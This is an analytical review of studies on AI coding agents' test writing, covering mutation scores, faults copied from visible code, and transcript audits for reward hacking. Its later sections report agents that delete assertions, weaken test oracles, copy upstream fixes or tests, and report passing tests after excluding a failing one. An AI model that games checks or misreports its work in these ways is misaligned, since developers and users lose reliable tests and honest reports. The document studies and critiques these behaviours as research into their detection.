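The better models seldom wrote a wrong test, and their programs followed most of the specification, but their tests missed about half or more of the broken requirements. For example, 94% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were valid, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find little wrong, but they killed only 38% of the mutants.

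When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program to run, its validity rate rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Unclear specifications therefore don't explain the low scores. The number of tests matters more. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suite has, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many. GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score also rose with more reasoning, from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest.

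The individual failures are often simple. The specification of ast-grep, a tool for searching code, requires its `run` command to accept several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the bug, whereas Claude Opus 5 tried two files and caught it. In another case, Claude Opus 5 asked the program for a script for Elvish, a command shell, but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands. The test therefore passed when a mutant produced a script for a different shell, an error any Elvish user would notice at once. The test isn't vacuous, since an empty output would fail it.

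Combining several agents' test suites would only slightly increase the share of mutants killed. Claude Opus 5's tests killed 54% of the 12,130 mutants in the pool, and adding the tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

These scores may be too low because selecting mutants that only one reference test kills favours obscure faults, and real bugs might be easier to catch. They may also be too high because the specifications are far more detailed than those of most software. On 30 projects with extensive documentation from their developers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from that documentation instead of the specifications.

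### Agents that planted their own bugs

Some agents in this benchmark made mutants without being told to. Egashira and colleagues searched the records of four models for commands that wrote a trial version of the program or mentioned mutation:

| Model | Runs with a trial program | Runs with mutants | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 149 of 165 | 33 of 165 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 102 of 165 | 12 of 165 | 37.9% |
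| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 of 165 | 4 of 165 | 28.6% |

Claude Opus 5 made mutants most often and had the highest score, but this is weak evidence that making mutants improves the tests. It also wrote far more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could by itself explain its lead. GPT-5.6 Sol made no mutants and still scored nine points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made a few. The published results compare only whole models. Better evidence would come from comparing Claude Opus 5's 33 runs with mutants to its other 132, or from telling the same model to use mutants on half of the projects.

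An agent that writes a trial program can copy the expected values for its tests from that program, as it might from existing code. If the trial program is wrong, the check against the reference implementation removes those tests, but outside a benchmark they would usually stay in the suite.

### Tests that come with a bug fix

Most tests that agents write accompany a change to existing software. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 6,728 successful fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues, written by 18 models using GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. About 81% of the fixes added or changed tests.

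They mainly asked how much of the code in each fix was necessary. They undid one block of changes at a time, reran the benchmark's own tests, and classified the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a fix were unneeded by this standard.

For 271 of the issues, they then planted 1,962 mutants in the code that an agent had changed:

| Tests | Mutants killed, all code | Needed code | Unneeded code |
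|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |
| Earlier versions of the test files the agent edited | 45.6% | not reported | not reported |

The agents' tests killed far more mutants than the earlier versions of the same test files, and they killed 102 mutants (5.2% of the total) that both the benchmark's tests and the earlier tests had missed.

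The agents' tests were much weaker on unneeded code, where more than two thirds of the mutants survived. The benchmark's tests did equally badly there, largely because code counts as unneeded only if those tests pass without it. That definition doesn't explain the agents' results, because agents can test anything they add. In additional checks by Goel and colleagues, removing an unneeded block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. Removing the other blocks had no effect in those checks, so some of the surviving mutants in them may have been equivalent.

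An agent's tests may therefore be good evidence for the fix it was asked to make but poor evidence for its other changes. A reviewer could check for this by calculating the mutation score separately for each block of a change. A single score for the whole change would hide weak tests of unneeded code, because only 237 of the 1,962 mutants were in that code.

The study covers only fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, so the agents were usually testing code that worked. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the tests an agent writes when its fix is wrong. The agents also rarely checked that their tests could fail. In 52% of the fixes that included tests, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary change to the code. Only 8.7% of the records showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. This share ranged from 38% of GPT-6 Astra's fixes to under 1% of Claude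 Opus 5.5's.

### One database at 100%, another at 25%

A model may have seen an open-source project's tests during training, so a high score on such a project might partly reflect memory. To examine this, Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, compared LevelDB, a small open-source database library from Google, with SAP HANA, a commercial database system with about 40 million lines of unpublished code. Bekmyradov used only one component of SAP HANA, with about 71,000 lines, because a mutation analysis of the whole system would have taken years of computation.

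The four models were GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder, all from 2025. A script gave each model one source file at a time, so the models did not work as agents. If the resulting tests failed to compile, the script sent back the error message, allowing up to ten repairs.

On SAP HANA, GPT-5 wrote the best suite from scratch, which killed 25.14% of the mutants. GPT-5 scored 27.46% when Bekmyradov repeated the experiment, and 10.25% without the header files, which declare what other parts of the program provide. On LevelDB, all four models scored 100% from the source files alone.

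The repairs made more tests compile but made some worse. With header files, the share of GPT-5's SAP HANA test files that compiled rose from 33% to 98%. In later attempts, though, models sometimes removed an error by deleting the assertion that caused it or by leaving the test empty. Bekmyradov found that most useful results appeared within five attempts, and that later attempts often produced empty tests or trivial assertions.

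An empty test checks nothing, but it raises the compilation rate as much as a good one. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiments, presents this as an example of a measure that stops being useful once it becomes a target. The script reported only compiler errors, so its feedback did not distinguish a repaired assertion from a deleted one. Neither publication counts the tests that lost their assertions, so it is unclear how much these deletions contributed to the low scores.

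The 100% scores need more explanation, because some of the LevelDB suites left much of the code unrun. Qwen3-Coder's suite ran 63% of the lines, and a test can't kill a mutant in a line it doesn't run. Bekmyradov defines the score as killed mutants divided by all mutants generated for the component, so the suite could score 100% only if none of those mutants were in the other 37% of the lines.

It seems likely that mutants in code the tests didn't run never entered the total, which would make 100% a score over covered mutants only. This could have happened because Bekmyradov ran the mutation tool on one test suite at a time and combined the results. Another possible reason is that the lines the tests didn't run contained nothing to mutate. Bekmyradov used only four groups of operators, which alter arithmetic, comparisons, boundaries (such as `<` to `<=`) and logical connectors, and many lines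 contain none of these. But this seems less likely, because more than a third of a database library would need to have no comparisons or arithmetic at all.

A perfect score is surprising even for covered code, because LevelDB had 1,773 mutants in one of Bekmyradov's counts, and a set that large would normally include some equivalent ones.

The comparison with people is misleading too. Bekmyradov gives the human tests for LevelDB a score of 52.8%, but only after removing a few broad test suites. One of these, DBTest, exercises the whole database and killed nearly 99% of the mutants by itself. With those suites included, the human tests also scored 100%. The models were free to write similarly broad tests, so their apparent lead comes largely from removing broad suites only from the human tests.

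Broad tests could also explain an odd result from a second experiment, in which the models extended a reduced set of human tests. Qwen3-Coder reached 99% on LevelDB and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 45%, although their suites covered similar shares of the code (62% and 65%). One suite may have included a test that ran the whole database.

Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two databases mainly to memorization. As evidence, they show a generated LevelDB test that closely resembles the human original. But the technical report uses the same pair to illustrate how models rewrote existing tests, so the model may have been given the original. They also acknowledge that the SAP HANA component is more than three times as large as LevelDB and more complicated. Memorization is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of harder code.

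### Why the scores cannot be compared

The same model can get very different scores on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8% in the study by Pasternak and colleagues and 55.5% on TestSuiteBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.4% and 37.7%. The tasks and the mutants both differed:

| Study | What the model had | Where the mutants came from | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues | the finished code | small rule-based edits across the project | 81.8% |
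| Egashira and colleagues | a specification, no code | an agent breaking one requirement at a time | 55.5% |
| Goel and colleagues | an issue and the code to fix | rule-based edits to the code the agent changed | 68.1% (all models together) |
| Bekmyradov, SAP HANA | source and header files | four groups of rule-based edits | 25.14% |
| Bekmyradov, LevelDB | source files | the same four groups | 100% |

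The way mutants are made can change a score by a factor of nearly two. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models on writing tests for software issues. The models' tests detected an average of 71.04% of mutants made by conventional methods, but only 39.81% of mutants that an agent wrote to be more realistic. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the seven, had a detection rate of 36.15%. A company could therefore report a score about 30 points higher for its model by choosing the easier mutants.

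The two studies' scores also have different denominators. TestSuiteBench leaves out equivalent mutants, whereas the sample used by Pasternak and colleagues probably includes some. No test can detect an equivalent mutant, so including them lowers the score and the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Scores are much safer to compare within a single benchmark than across benchmarks, provided that every suite is run against the same mutants. Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both studies that tested them. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable, but the fact that both studies rank the models the same way is some evidence that Opus 5 writes stronger suites.

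The scores also go out of date quickly. Bekmyradov's four models were more than a year old by late 2026, and Goel and colleagues had already tested models newer than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models may well write stronger test suites, but a higher mutation score wouldn't show that they had stopped writing vacuous tests or approving bugs.

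## Experiments in which a model tests code it has already seen

A model that has read faulty code may copy the fault into its tests, and mutants of that code cannot expose the mistake. Researchers can measure how often this happens by controlling what the model sees before it writes tests and running the tests on both the faulty program and a correct one. A test catches the fault if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. A test that passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one has copied the fault, like the test that expected a charge of 5 for an order of exactly 50.

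### The same tests with and without the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They had five models each write ten programs for every task in three collections of short Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). They discarded programs that were correct, that crashed, or that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. From the rest, they kept the one program per task that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining programs mostly worked and had faults that were easy to miss.

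The models then wrote tests under several conditions. In a fresh session, a model saw only the task description, only the faulty program, or both. Another condition imitated how people use coding agents. The conversation already contained a request for code and the faulty program as the model's answer, and the user then asked for tests. The models were allowed to repair tests that did not compile, but not tests that failed. This restriction matters because a model can easily make a failing test pass by changing it to expect the program's wrong output.

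Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points each condition lost compared with the description alone:

| Model | Description and code | Code in the same conversation | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-checking | Summary of the code first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
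| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

The last three columns show attempts to fix the problem by prompting while the model could still see the code, none of which worked. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference for four models and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also reasoned before answering in every condition, and they lost about as much as the others. This is not very surprising, since careful reasoning about what a program returns leads a model to the program's actual output.

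Models that saw both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better on average than models that saw the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests when it checked its own work than when it worked from the description alone (7,789 compared with 4,374), but those tests caught fewer faults. Thoroughness does not explain the difference, because line coverage was above 95% in nearly every condition that included a description. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults, meaning that fewer of them used an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. They still caught more, so their expected values must have been right more often. Seeing the code seems to help a model choose inputs but make its expected values less accurate. A mutation score calculated on the same code would be higher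 because of the better inputs but would not reflect the less accurate expected values.

Konstantinou and colleagues use the term error propagation for this effect, in which a fault in one step of a workflow becomes part of the input to the next. The loss was about the same whether the researchers pasted the code into a new session or left it in the conversation. Their workflow had only two steps, writing code and writing tests. An agent that then used those tests to check its repairs could carry the fault further, but the experiment did not test this.

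Even when the model could not see the code, its tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked faults that were hard to catch. A model may also misread a task description in the same way when it writes the program and when it writes the tests, and hiding the code would not prevent that.

### Earlier experiments

The effect was already visible in older models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, compared five prompts on 470 short Python tasks. Their 11 models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and several small open models. Averaged over the three sets of tasks, the results were:

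| What the model saw | Validity rate of its tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

The study mainly compares models shown correct code with models shown faulty code, and the validity rate falls from 73.9% to 47.1%. That comparison exaggerates the harm of seeing faulty code for an agent testing its own work, because a model that sees correct code can copy correct answers from it. A more relevant comparison is between the description alone and the description with the faulty code. Adding the faulty code cut the validity rate by 25 points, but the share of faulty programs caught fell by only 6 points. A suite needs only one valid test that exposes the fault, so it can catch the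 fault even if many of its other tests are wrong. The faults were also easier to catch than those in the 2026 experiment, which may be why the description still helped so much when the code was present.

Huang and colleagues also tried real bugs from open-source projects. The models produced correct tests for only 41 of 993 tasks. For those 41, the researchers report that bug detection fell 47% with faulty code, from 13.5% to 7.1%. These figures count a task only if every test for it was valid. When the researchers counted valid tests separately, detection fell much less, from 35.3% to 31.0%.

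In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked four models whether a given assertion was correct. The assertions came from tests for 24 Java projects, and the researchers planted bugs in some of the code. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when the code shown with them was correct, but only 47% when it was buggy. For the other three models, the acceptance rate was 7 to 16 percentage points lower with buggy code.

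All four models also judged assertions less accurately when the researchers gave tests and variables meaningless names such as `test0` and `var1`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 points. A test name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` gives the model some evidence of the intended behaviour that does not come from the implementation. The models wrote their own assertions only for correct code, so that part of the study cannot show how often they would have approved a bug.

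### Strong assertions can still approve bugs

Results are more favourable in studies that assume the code is correct. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, collected 13,866 assertions that developers of 135 Java projects had written after September 1, 2024. The ten models tested had finished training before then, so they could not have memorised the assertions. The researchers removed each assertion and asked a model to write a replacement, given the earlier lines of the test and the methods it called. On the projects used for mutation analysis, the models' assertions had a mutation score of 43% on average, and the developers' had 45%.

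This is good evidence that models can write assertions about as strict as people's, but not that the assertions are independent of the code, because the procedure deleted any generated assertion that failed on the current program, even if it failed because the program had a bug.

Such filters can remove a large share of the tests. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) excluded failing tests before they calculated mutation scores for six Java projects. Almost 43% of the generated tests did not pass. Most of these were probably wrong, but any that had found bugs would not have changed the scores.

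### When a model trusts its memory over the code

The tests a model writes do not always copy what the code does. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) gave eight models short Java and Python programs from a public dataset and kept those for which a model's tests all passed. They then edited each program and had the model write new tests from the edited code in a fresh session, with no description. Some edits changed the program's behaviour, such as turning `+` into `-`, and others left it the same, such as adding an empty loop or renaming a variable.

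After edits that changed the behaviour, 66.5% of the new tests passed on average. After edits that preserved it, 78.9% passed.

The models wrote new tests for every version, so the second figure does not show existing tests breaking when the code's details changed, as anchored tests should. The starting pass rate was 100% only because the researchers had selected programs with perfect results. Filling the quota for Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2,155 Python programs. The unedited programs did not get a second round of tests, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall to 78.9% came from the edits rather than ordinary variation. If the edits caused some of it, the models were responding to names, comments and layout as well as to what the program does.

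Of 119,163 tests written for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed, and 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. For example, one program counted the distinct strings in a list, and an edit made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings that expected 10, although the edited program it was given would return 9.

Haroon and colleagues treat the edited program as the new requirement, so they count this test as a failure to adapt. If the edit had been a bug, the same test would have caught it. The model apparently recognised a familiar problem and relied on what such programs usually do. On textbook exercises, that memory can protect a model against anchoring on the code it is testing, but it has no such memory of a particular shop's delivery charges. The analysis covers only failing tests, so it does not show what share of the passing tests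 had adopted the changed behaviour.

### Faulty changes in real projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured that share in larger and less familiar code. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted small faults in the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and had it write a test for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to revise the test until the test ran those lines and passed.

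| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Catches the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that accepted a fault as correct behaviour were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that caught one. In one SciPy change, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. In nearly all the cases the researchers could compare, the accepted behaviour had not existed before the pull request, so the model had taken it from the new code.

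A pipeline that keeps only passing tests would have discarded every test that caught a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests only to count them.

The researchers also carried the faults and tests forward through as many as 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests that had passed with a fault in the code still did. This is largely expected, because they reinserted the same fault each time.

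### Writing the tests first

One possible solution is to write tests before the code, as in test-driven development, where a programmer writes one failing test, then just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. Thoughtworks' *TDD inside the agent loop*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, compares agents told to work this way with agents left to choose their own order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built several small business programs from scratch, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the results without being told how the agent had worked.

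Test-driven runs did no better than ordinary ones. On the medium-sized task, two ordinary runs had mutation scores of 84.2% and 89.6%, and four test-driven runs ranged from 77.3% to 90.2%. Some test-driven suites still checked the program's output against itself. One program added the number of employees to a total in dollars, and a test required that wrong total. The test-driven runs used about three to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), although much of that was cheap rereading of earlier text.

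The comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Thoughtworks used the same two ordinary programs in all three rounds of the medium task, and none of the agents followed the test-driven procedure perfectly. The choice of measure is a bigger problem, because a mutation score would not show whether writing the tests first had made their expected values more independent of the code.

The results do not contradict the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, who call their description-only condition a "test-driven workflow" but had their models write all the tests in a session that never contained the program. An agent that alternates between tests and code has seen its own code by the time it writes the second test, and it may have planned the implementation before writing the first. The important factor seems to be whether the code is in the model's context, the text it is working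 from. Writing tests first helps at most by keeping the code out of that context.

### A separate session or a separate model

A fresh session helps if it leaves out the code. In the 2026 experiment, models that saw the code in a fresh session did about as badly as models that had it in their conversation history. A team that opens a new session and tells the agent to "write tests for this file" is therefore still showing it the code, which is the main source of the problem.

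A single model might also misread the task twice. Using a second model might help with that, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared code that a model had written itself with code from elsewhere. Replacing correct code with faulty code cut the validity rate of the tests by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it. The effect was reversed for some models, so the average is not very reliable. Still, it gives no reason to think that a second model would avoid being misled by a fault in code it could see. It is safer for the second model to write its expected values before it reads the program.

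### Writing the tests from the specification

Writing tests only from a description is the best-supported approach, and the description does not need to be very good. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their experiment on MBPP with descriptions that were deliberately incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Tests written from these caught 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from both the normal description and the code.

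This advantage may not hold for vaguer requests in ordinary software work. MBPP tasks are short exercises, and a model can often guess the intended behaviour from a few words. If a request doesn't mention what happens to an order of exactly 50, a model has to guess unless it has the code, in which case it will at least describe what the program does now.

Hiding the code from the model also doesn't make its tests thorough, as the TestSuiteBench scores showed. The suites that Hamidi and colleagues corrected using the description still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

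A reasonable compromise is to let the model read the code to choose inputs, and to get the expected results from a separate session that sees only the specification. This would use the apparent strength of each condition in the 2026 experiment, which did not test the combination.

### How well each design isolates the effect

To show that seeing the code causes the problem, an experiment has to keep the model, task and fault the same and change only whether the code is visible. Most of these studies changed something else:

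| Study | What it compared | What limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026 | faulty code visible or hidden | short functions, and faults chosen to be hard |
| Huang and colleagues | faulty, correct or no code | older models, and no hidden-code condition for the real bugs |
| Konstantinou and colleagues, 2024 | buggy or correct code | models judged assertions instead of writing them |
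| Molinelli and colleagues | models' and developers' assertions | failing assertions deleted |
| Haroon and colleagues | original and edited programs | familiar programs, selected for perfect first results |
| Charoosaei and colleagues | tests that approve and catch faults | every model saw the code and revised its tests until they passed |
| Thoughtworks | two ways of working in one session | few runs, and no measure of independence |

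The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from the first two studies, which used short Python functions. The study of pull requests shows that models also write tests that pass on faulty code in large projects, but the model may have first written some of those tests with the correct expected result and then changed it during revision. Separating the effect of revision from the effect of seeing the code would require running the model on the same pull requests with a written description of each change but not the code.

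## Agent transcripts and the question of intent

A kill count of zero suggests that a test may be faulty, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote it. The transcript sometimes does, because it records the commands the agent ran, the versions of the test it tried and often some of its reasoning. Researchers who search transcripts for reward hacking have had to decide whether an empty test counts.

### An audit of 2,499 runs

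Microsoft Research's *FrogNano* has the most explicit rules for this. The researchers trained a small coding agent and audited its behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. The agent received an issue and a copy of the repository, and could edit any file, run any command and use the internet. After each run, the grading software discarded the agent's changes to any file that the hidden tests would replace, added the hidden tests and ran them. The agent earned the reward only if all the hidden tests passed.

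The audit first used simple rules to search the commands, edits and final messages for suspicious signs, such as a changed test file or a search through the repository's history. These rules flagged 546 of the 2,499 runs. Language models then judged each flagged run, using the agent's patch, the reference fix and the suspicious steps, and confirmed 31 as reward hacking. Many of the other flagged runs were ordinary work, such as adding a test for the bug or finding the old commit that caused it. The models did not examine the 1,953 runs that the rules did not flag, so the audit would have missed any reward hacking in them.

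The judges recorded separately whether a behaviour was present and whether it was effective, meaning it could plausibly have changed the reward. Loosening an assertion in a file that the grader will overwrite counts as present but not effective. If the grader doesn't overwrite the file, the same edit counts as both, because it could hide damage to an existing feature. Most of the confirmed hacks were edits to files that the grader overwrote.

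### An assertion that accepts every number

The audit's category for new tests that cannot fail, the "vacuous self-authored test", also covers assertions that have nothing to do with the code under test. Its example comes from a task in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the agent wanted to check that a list of thresholds lay between 0 and 1:

```python
assert np.logical_or(thresholds <= 1, thresholds >= 0).all()
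```

The agent should have used `logical_and`. Every number is at most 1 or at least 0, so the version with "or" accepts values that are clearly out of range:

| Threshold | At most 1 | At least 0 | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | yes | no | passes | fails |
| 0.4 | yes | yes | passes | passes |
| 1.7 | no | yes | passes | fails |

A mutant that changed a threshold to 1.7 or −3 would survive this test. The test could kill only mutants that crashed or produced the special value "not a number", which fails both comparisons.

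The audit never counts such a test as reward hacking by itself. The hidden tests decide the reward, so an empty test can rarely change it, and the judges' instructions say that the test "may be an honest slip". Writing "or" for "and" is an easy mistake. The audit therefore records the test as a problem of honest reporting, along with claims that tests passed when the transcript shows no passing run. The judges had to keep their confidence below 70% unless the agent claimed that the test validated its fix.

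The steps before the final version could show whether this was a slip. If the agent first wrote "and", saw the test fail and then switched to "or", it probably made the change to get the test to pass rather than to check the code. The instructions quote only the finished assertion, so readers cannot tell whether that happened.

The 31 confirmed hacks also do not show how common vacuous tests were, because a run whose only fault was an empty test was judged clean.

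### Conflicting figures

The paper reports several different rates of attempted hacking. The 31 confirmed cases are 1.24% of the 2,499 runs, but the rate is 2.5% in the main text and 3.07% in a chart of the types of attempt. These figures may describe different sets of runs. A rate of 3.07% would fit 46 cases in 1,500 runs, or three runs of each of the 500 tasks. The total of 2,499 is one short of five runs of each task. The paper also describes the audit's scope inconsistently, as the final round of training in one place and several rounds in another.

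More seriously, the paper is inconsistent about whether any attempt succeeded. It reports that the grading software and infrastructure blocked them all, but its worked example, from the web framework Django, is a run with full reward that it calls "a confirmed effective reward-hacking case". In that run, the agent downloaded the pull request that had originally fixed the issue, including the changes to the tests, and submitted a patch that differed from the official one only in the wording of a comment.

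The definition of "effective" doesn't resolve this, since the paper also gives the rate of effective hacks as zero. The example may come from a run outside the audited set, since the researchers trained the fifth round twice. Or the zero may describe only edits to tests, which the grader can undo by overwriting the files, though this doesn't stop an agent from copying a published fix. It is safer to conclude that at least one hack earned a reward, though the agent might have solved the task anyway, since it had already found an earlier commit about the same behaviour.

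### When an agent's own test matters

A vacuous test is a hack only if the agent stands to gain from it. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent gains almost nothing from such a test because hidden tests decide the result. Chen and colleagues examined how much agents' own tests matter on this benchmark. They took four models' published runs and repeated the same 500 tasks with a different prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file and the other two, which usually wrote tests, not to write any.

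| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. In 84% of the 1,363 cases where a model started or stopped writing tests as instructed, the outcome did not change.

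These results do not show that the tests were useless. Each task had only one run per prompt, some of the original runs used an older version of the agent software, and a model that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better. On the tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 and gained 28, which hints that its tests had helped to some extent.

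An agent in this position has no reason to write an empty test on purpose, because the test can't raise its score and a real one might reveal a mistake in its fix. The training in *FrogNano* even slightly discouraged unnecessary tests, because from the third of five rounds a successful run received a lower reward if it used more than a set number of tokens. Yet the share of runs with a verification step rose from 53% before training to 94% afterwards, even though nothing rewarded the checks themselves.

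The incentive is stronger when the tests are the product. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing runs from five benchmarks, including the part of SWE Atlas that grades agents on the tests they write. On that part, they found cheating on 0% to 10% of the tasks they compared, depending on the model, with Claude Fable 5 highest at 5 of 50. Their definition of test manipulation includes adding "semantically empty tests", but only if these affected the grade. In the SWE Atlas case they describe in most detail, Fable 5 instead downloaded the project's own test file and copied it word for word. A copied test can kill as many mutants as the original, so a kill count would not have raised suspicion.

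An agent can also gain by weakening an existing test that the grader leaves in place. *The Verification Horizon* reports tampering with test oracles in 3.69% of one Qwen model's training runs. These runs passed the grader 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so the tampering did not seem to help. But the researchers had already closed several loopholes, and an agent may be more likely to tamper when it is failing.

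Some training methods make the reward depend directly on the agent's own tests. In ordinary use there is no automatic reward, but a user who sees the tests pass may accept the code without reading it. The Qwen team also trained models on feedback from engineers who used its coding assistant, and treated accepting a result and moving on to the next request as approval. An empty test that persuaded a user to move on could therefore earn approval. Users also have reason to distrust the agent's final message. In *FrogNano*, confident language appeared in the final messages of 65% of failed training runs, only 7 percentage points less often than in successful ones.

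### Judging intent from a transcript

Luo and colleagues generally call a pass a violation only if there is evidence that the agent used a specific method of cheating, that it knew what it was doing, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. They do not require separate evidence of knowledge when the act is deceptive in itself. If the pass was undeserved but the evidence falls short, they call it only "unearned".

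Sometimes the transcript shows that the agent knew about the problem. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 saw a test fail and wrote that its own change was the cause. It then excluded the package containing that test, ran the rest in a short mode that would have skipped the test anyway, and reported that the tests had passed. In the 75 Codex transcripts with faulty oracles described earlier, the agent's own words also often revealed the fault.

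Careful readers disagree about other cases. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other. Their automated judges matched the agreed label in all 31 cases, but these were presumably the easier ones.

Evidence from inside the model might eventually help establish intent. In April, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card's findings, researchers gave the model an inequality that cannot be proved and tracked internal activity that they associate with desperation. This activity grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed, then dropped sharply when it settled on a trivial shortcut. Presumably, no such build-up would precede a mistyped "or". But this was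 a single example, involving a proof rather than tests, and a transcript would also show the repeated failures.

### What each detector examines

Most methods of detecting reward hacking examine the agent's solution, so they can easily miss a bad test. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detection methods: tests hidden from the agent, records of edits to test files, and language models as judges. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agents could read and change both files. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

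The hidden tests did not reliably identify cheating. Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers read them and classed seven as reward hacking, three as partial methods that worked only for some inputs, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial methods, all by Claude, passed every test, and some agents hard-coded so few answers that they failed even the visible tests.

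The edit records flagged six runs, all by Gemini. In five of them, the agent deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it changed the script and removed the time limit. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, although the solution also passed the original script. None of the six edits improved a result, so edit records need as much interpretation as kill counts do.

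The judges, which saw only the problem and the finished solution, did best. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and people reviewed the flagged solutions but only spot-checked the rest. Short contest problems are also easier to judge than changes to a large repository, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge.

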